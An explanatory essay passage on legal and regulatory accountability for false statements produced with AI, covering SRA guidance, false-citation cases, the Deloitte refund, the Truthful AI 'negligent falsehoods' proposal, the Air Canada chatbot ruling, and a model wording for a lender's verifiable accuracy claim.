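In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) expanded its guidance on supervision in June 2026 to address AI. The SRA says the new guidance covers how and when solicitors delegate tasks and how they can show responsibility for the work through direction, supervision and control. The SRA issued a warning notice in August, after 42 reports of possible AI misuse in a year, according to the New Law Journal.

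The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026) points out that AI has no legal personality, so solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. Supervisors of junior colleagues can also face discipline if false citations reach a court without adequate review. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court referred a solicitor and a barrister to their regulators over false citations. The SRA discusses the case and concludes that relying on AI output would be no defence. In a 2026 family case, the court found that an unregistered barrister had misled it with invented material, even though she hadn't intended to.

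A law firm therefore can't pass its professional duty on to a vendor. It could still ask the vendor for compensation under their contract, which is one reason to get the vendor's accuracy claims in writing.

Consultants face similar consequences through their contracts. In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government the last instalment of its fee of about A$440,000. Its report on a computer system that penalises jobseekers contained references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a GPT-4o model, and the government department said the recommendations hadn't changed. But the client had also paid for evidence, and a reader who finds one invented source has good reason to doubt the others.

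### A standard of negligent falsehoods

These cases judge people, but a regulator could also judge an AI system's statements directly. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed such a standard in *Truthful AI* (2021). They distinguish an honest system, which asserts only what it believes, from a truthful one, whose statements are true. They prefer to regulate truthfulness because an outsider can check whether a statement is true without working out what the system believes. A system under pressure to make a false statement could also satisfy an honesty rule by coming to believe the statement.

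Evans and colleagues accept that perfect truthfulness is impossible. They would therefore forbid only "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Certification bodies would test systems before release, and adjudication bodies would rule on disputed statements. Industry or government could set up these bodies, and the standard could become stricter as the technology improves.

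Under this standard, an agent that reports 4,000 from a clearly printed payslip showing 3,400 has stated a negligent falsehood, because other systems would have read it correctly. An agent that accepts an excellent forgery probably hasn't been negligent. If most lenders' systems start checking payroll records directly, though, accepting the same forgery without checking could become negligent.

Evans and colleagues worry mainly that whoever rules on truth could use that power for censorship or propaganda, or could entrench a mistaken view. They suggest targeting only egregious falsehoods, letting AI systems propose unconventional theories, and not tying adjudicators closely to their earlier rulings. The danger seems small when the question is an applicant's income, which payroll and tax records can usually settle, and much greater for contested questions of history or economics.

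This standard is also weak when different systems make the same errors. If all current systems misread the same kind of pay slip, none of them falls short of it, and the applicant has no remedy. A regulator could avoid this by also asking whether a person would have noticed the mistake.

Existing negligence law covers some of these cases. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The 2021 proposal would instead compare the chatbot's statement with what other AI systems could have recognised.

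### How a lender could word its claim

"Our system is truthful by design" gives a customer or examiner nothing to check. The lender in the loan example could publish a statement like the following, in which all the figures are invented:

> For salaried applicants, the system reports that an applicant meets the debt limit only if software has confirmed that recorded monthly debts are at most 43% of recorded monthly income. Income means basic pay before tax, without overtime. Income comes from the employer's payroll service and debts from one credit agency, and both records are at most 30 days old. We assume that they are correct and complete. The system cannot detect a payroll error or a debt missing from the credit report. From January to June 2026, the system gave a result for 8,200 of 10,000 applications and sent the rest to loan officers. We took a random sample of 3,000 applicants whom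 it had reported as meeting the limit, and checked their details with employers and a second credit agency. Twelve did not meet it, an error rate of 0.4%, and we are 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.65%. Maria Jensen, head of consumer lending, is responsible for these results and for correcting mistakes.

The promise in the first paragraph covers only a comparison between two recorded numbers, which software can enforce. That paragraph also defines "income". The assumptions in the second paragraph cover the possibility of a wrong pay slip. The error rate in the third paragraph is measured against what applicants actually earn and owe, so it includes payroll errors that the software can't detect.

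The claim includes the definition and method that Texas required of Pieces, and the kind of accuracy figure that the AI Act will require from December 2027. Its error rate covers only applicants who wrongly passed. People whom the system wrongly rejects also suffer, so the lender should measure and publish the rate of wrong rejections separately.

A statement this long won't fit in an advertisement. A shorter version could read: "Checks recorded debts against recorded income. In our 2026 audit, 4 in 1,000 passes were wrong." "Passes" is more accurate than "approvals", which would suggest that the lender checked the whole lending decision and not just the debt limit. The lender has to repeat the audit before it uses the figure to advertise a new model.
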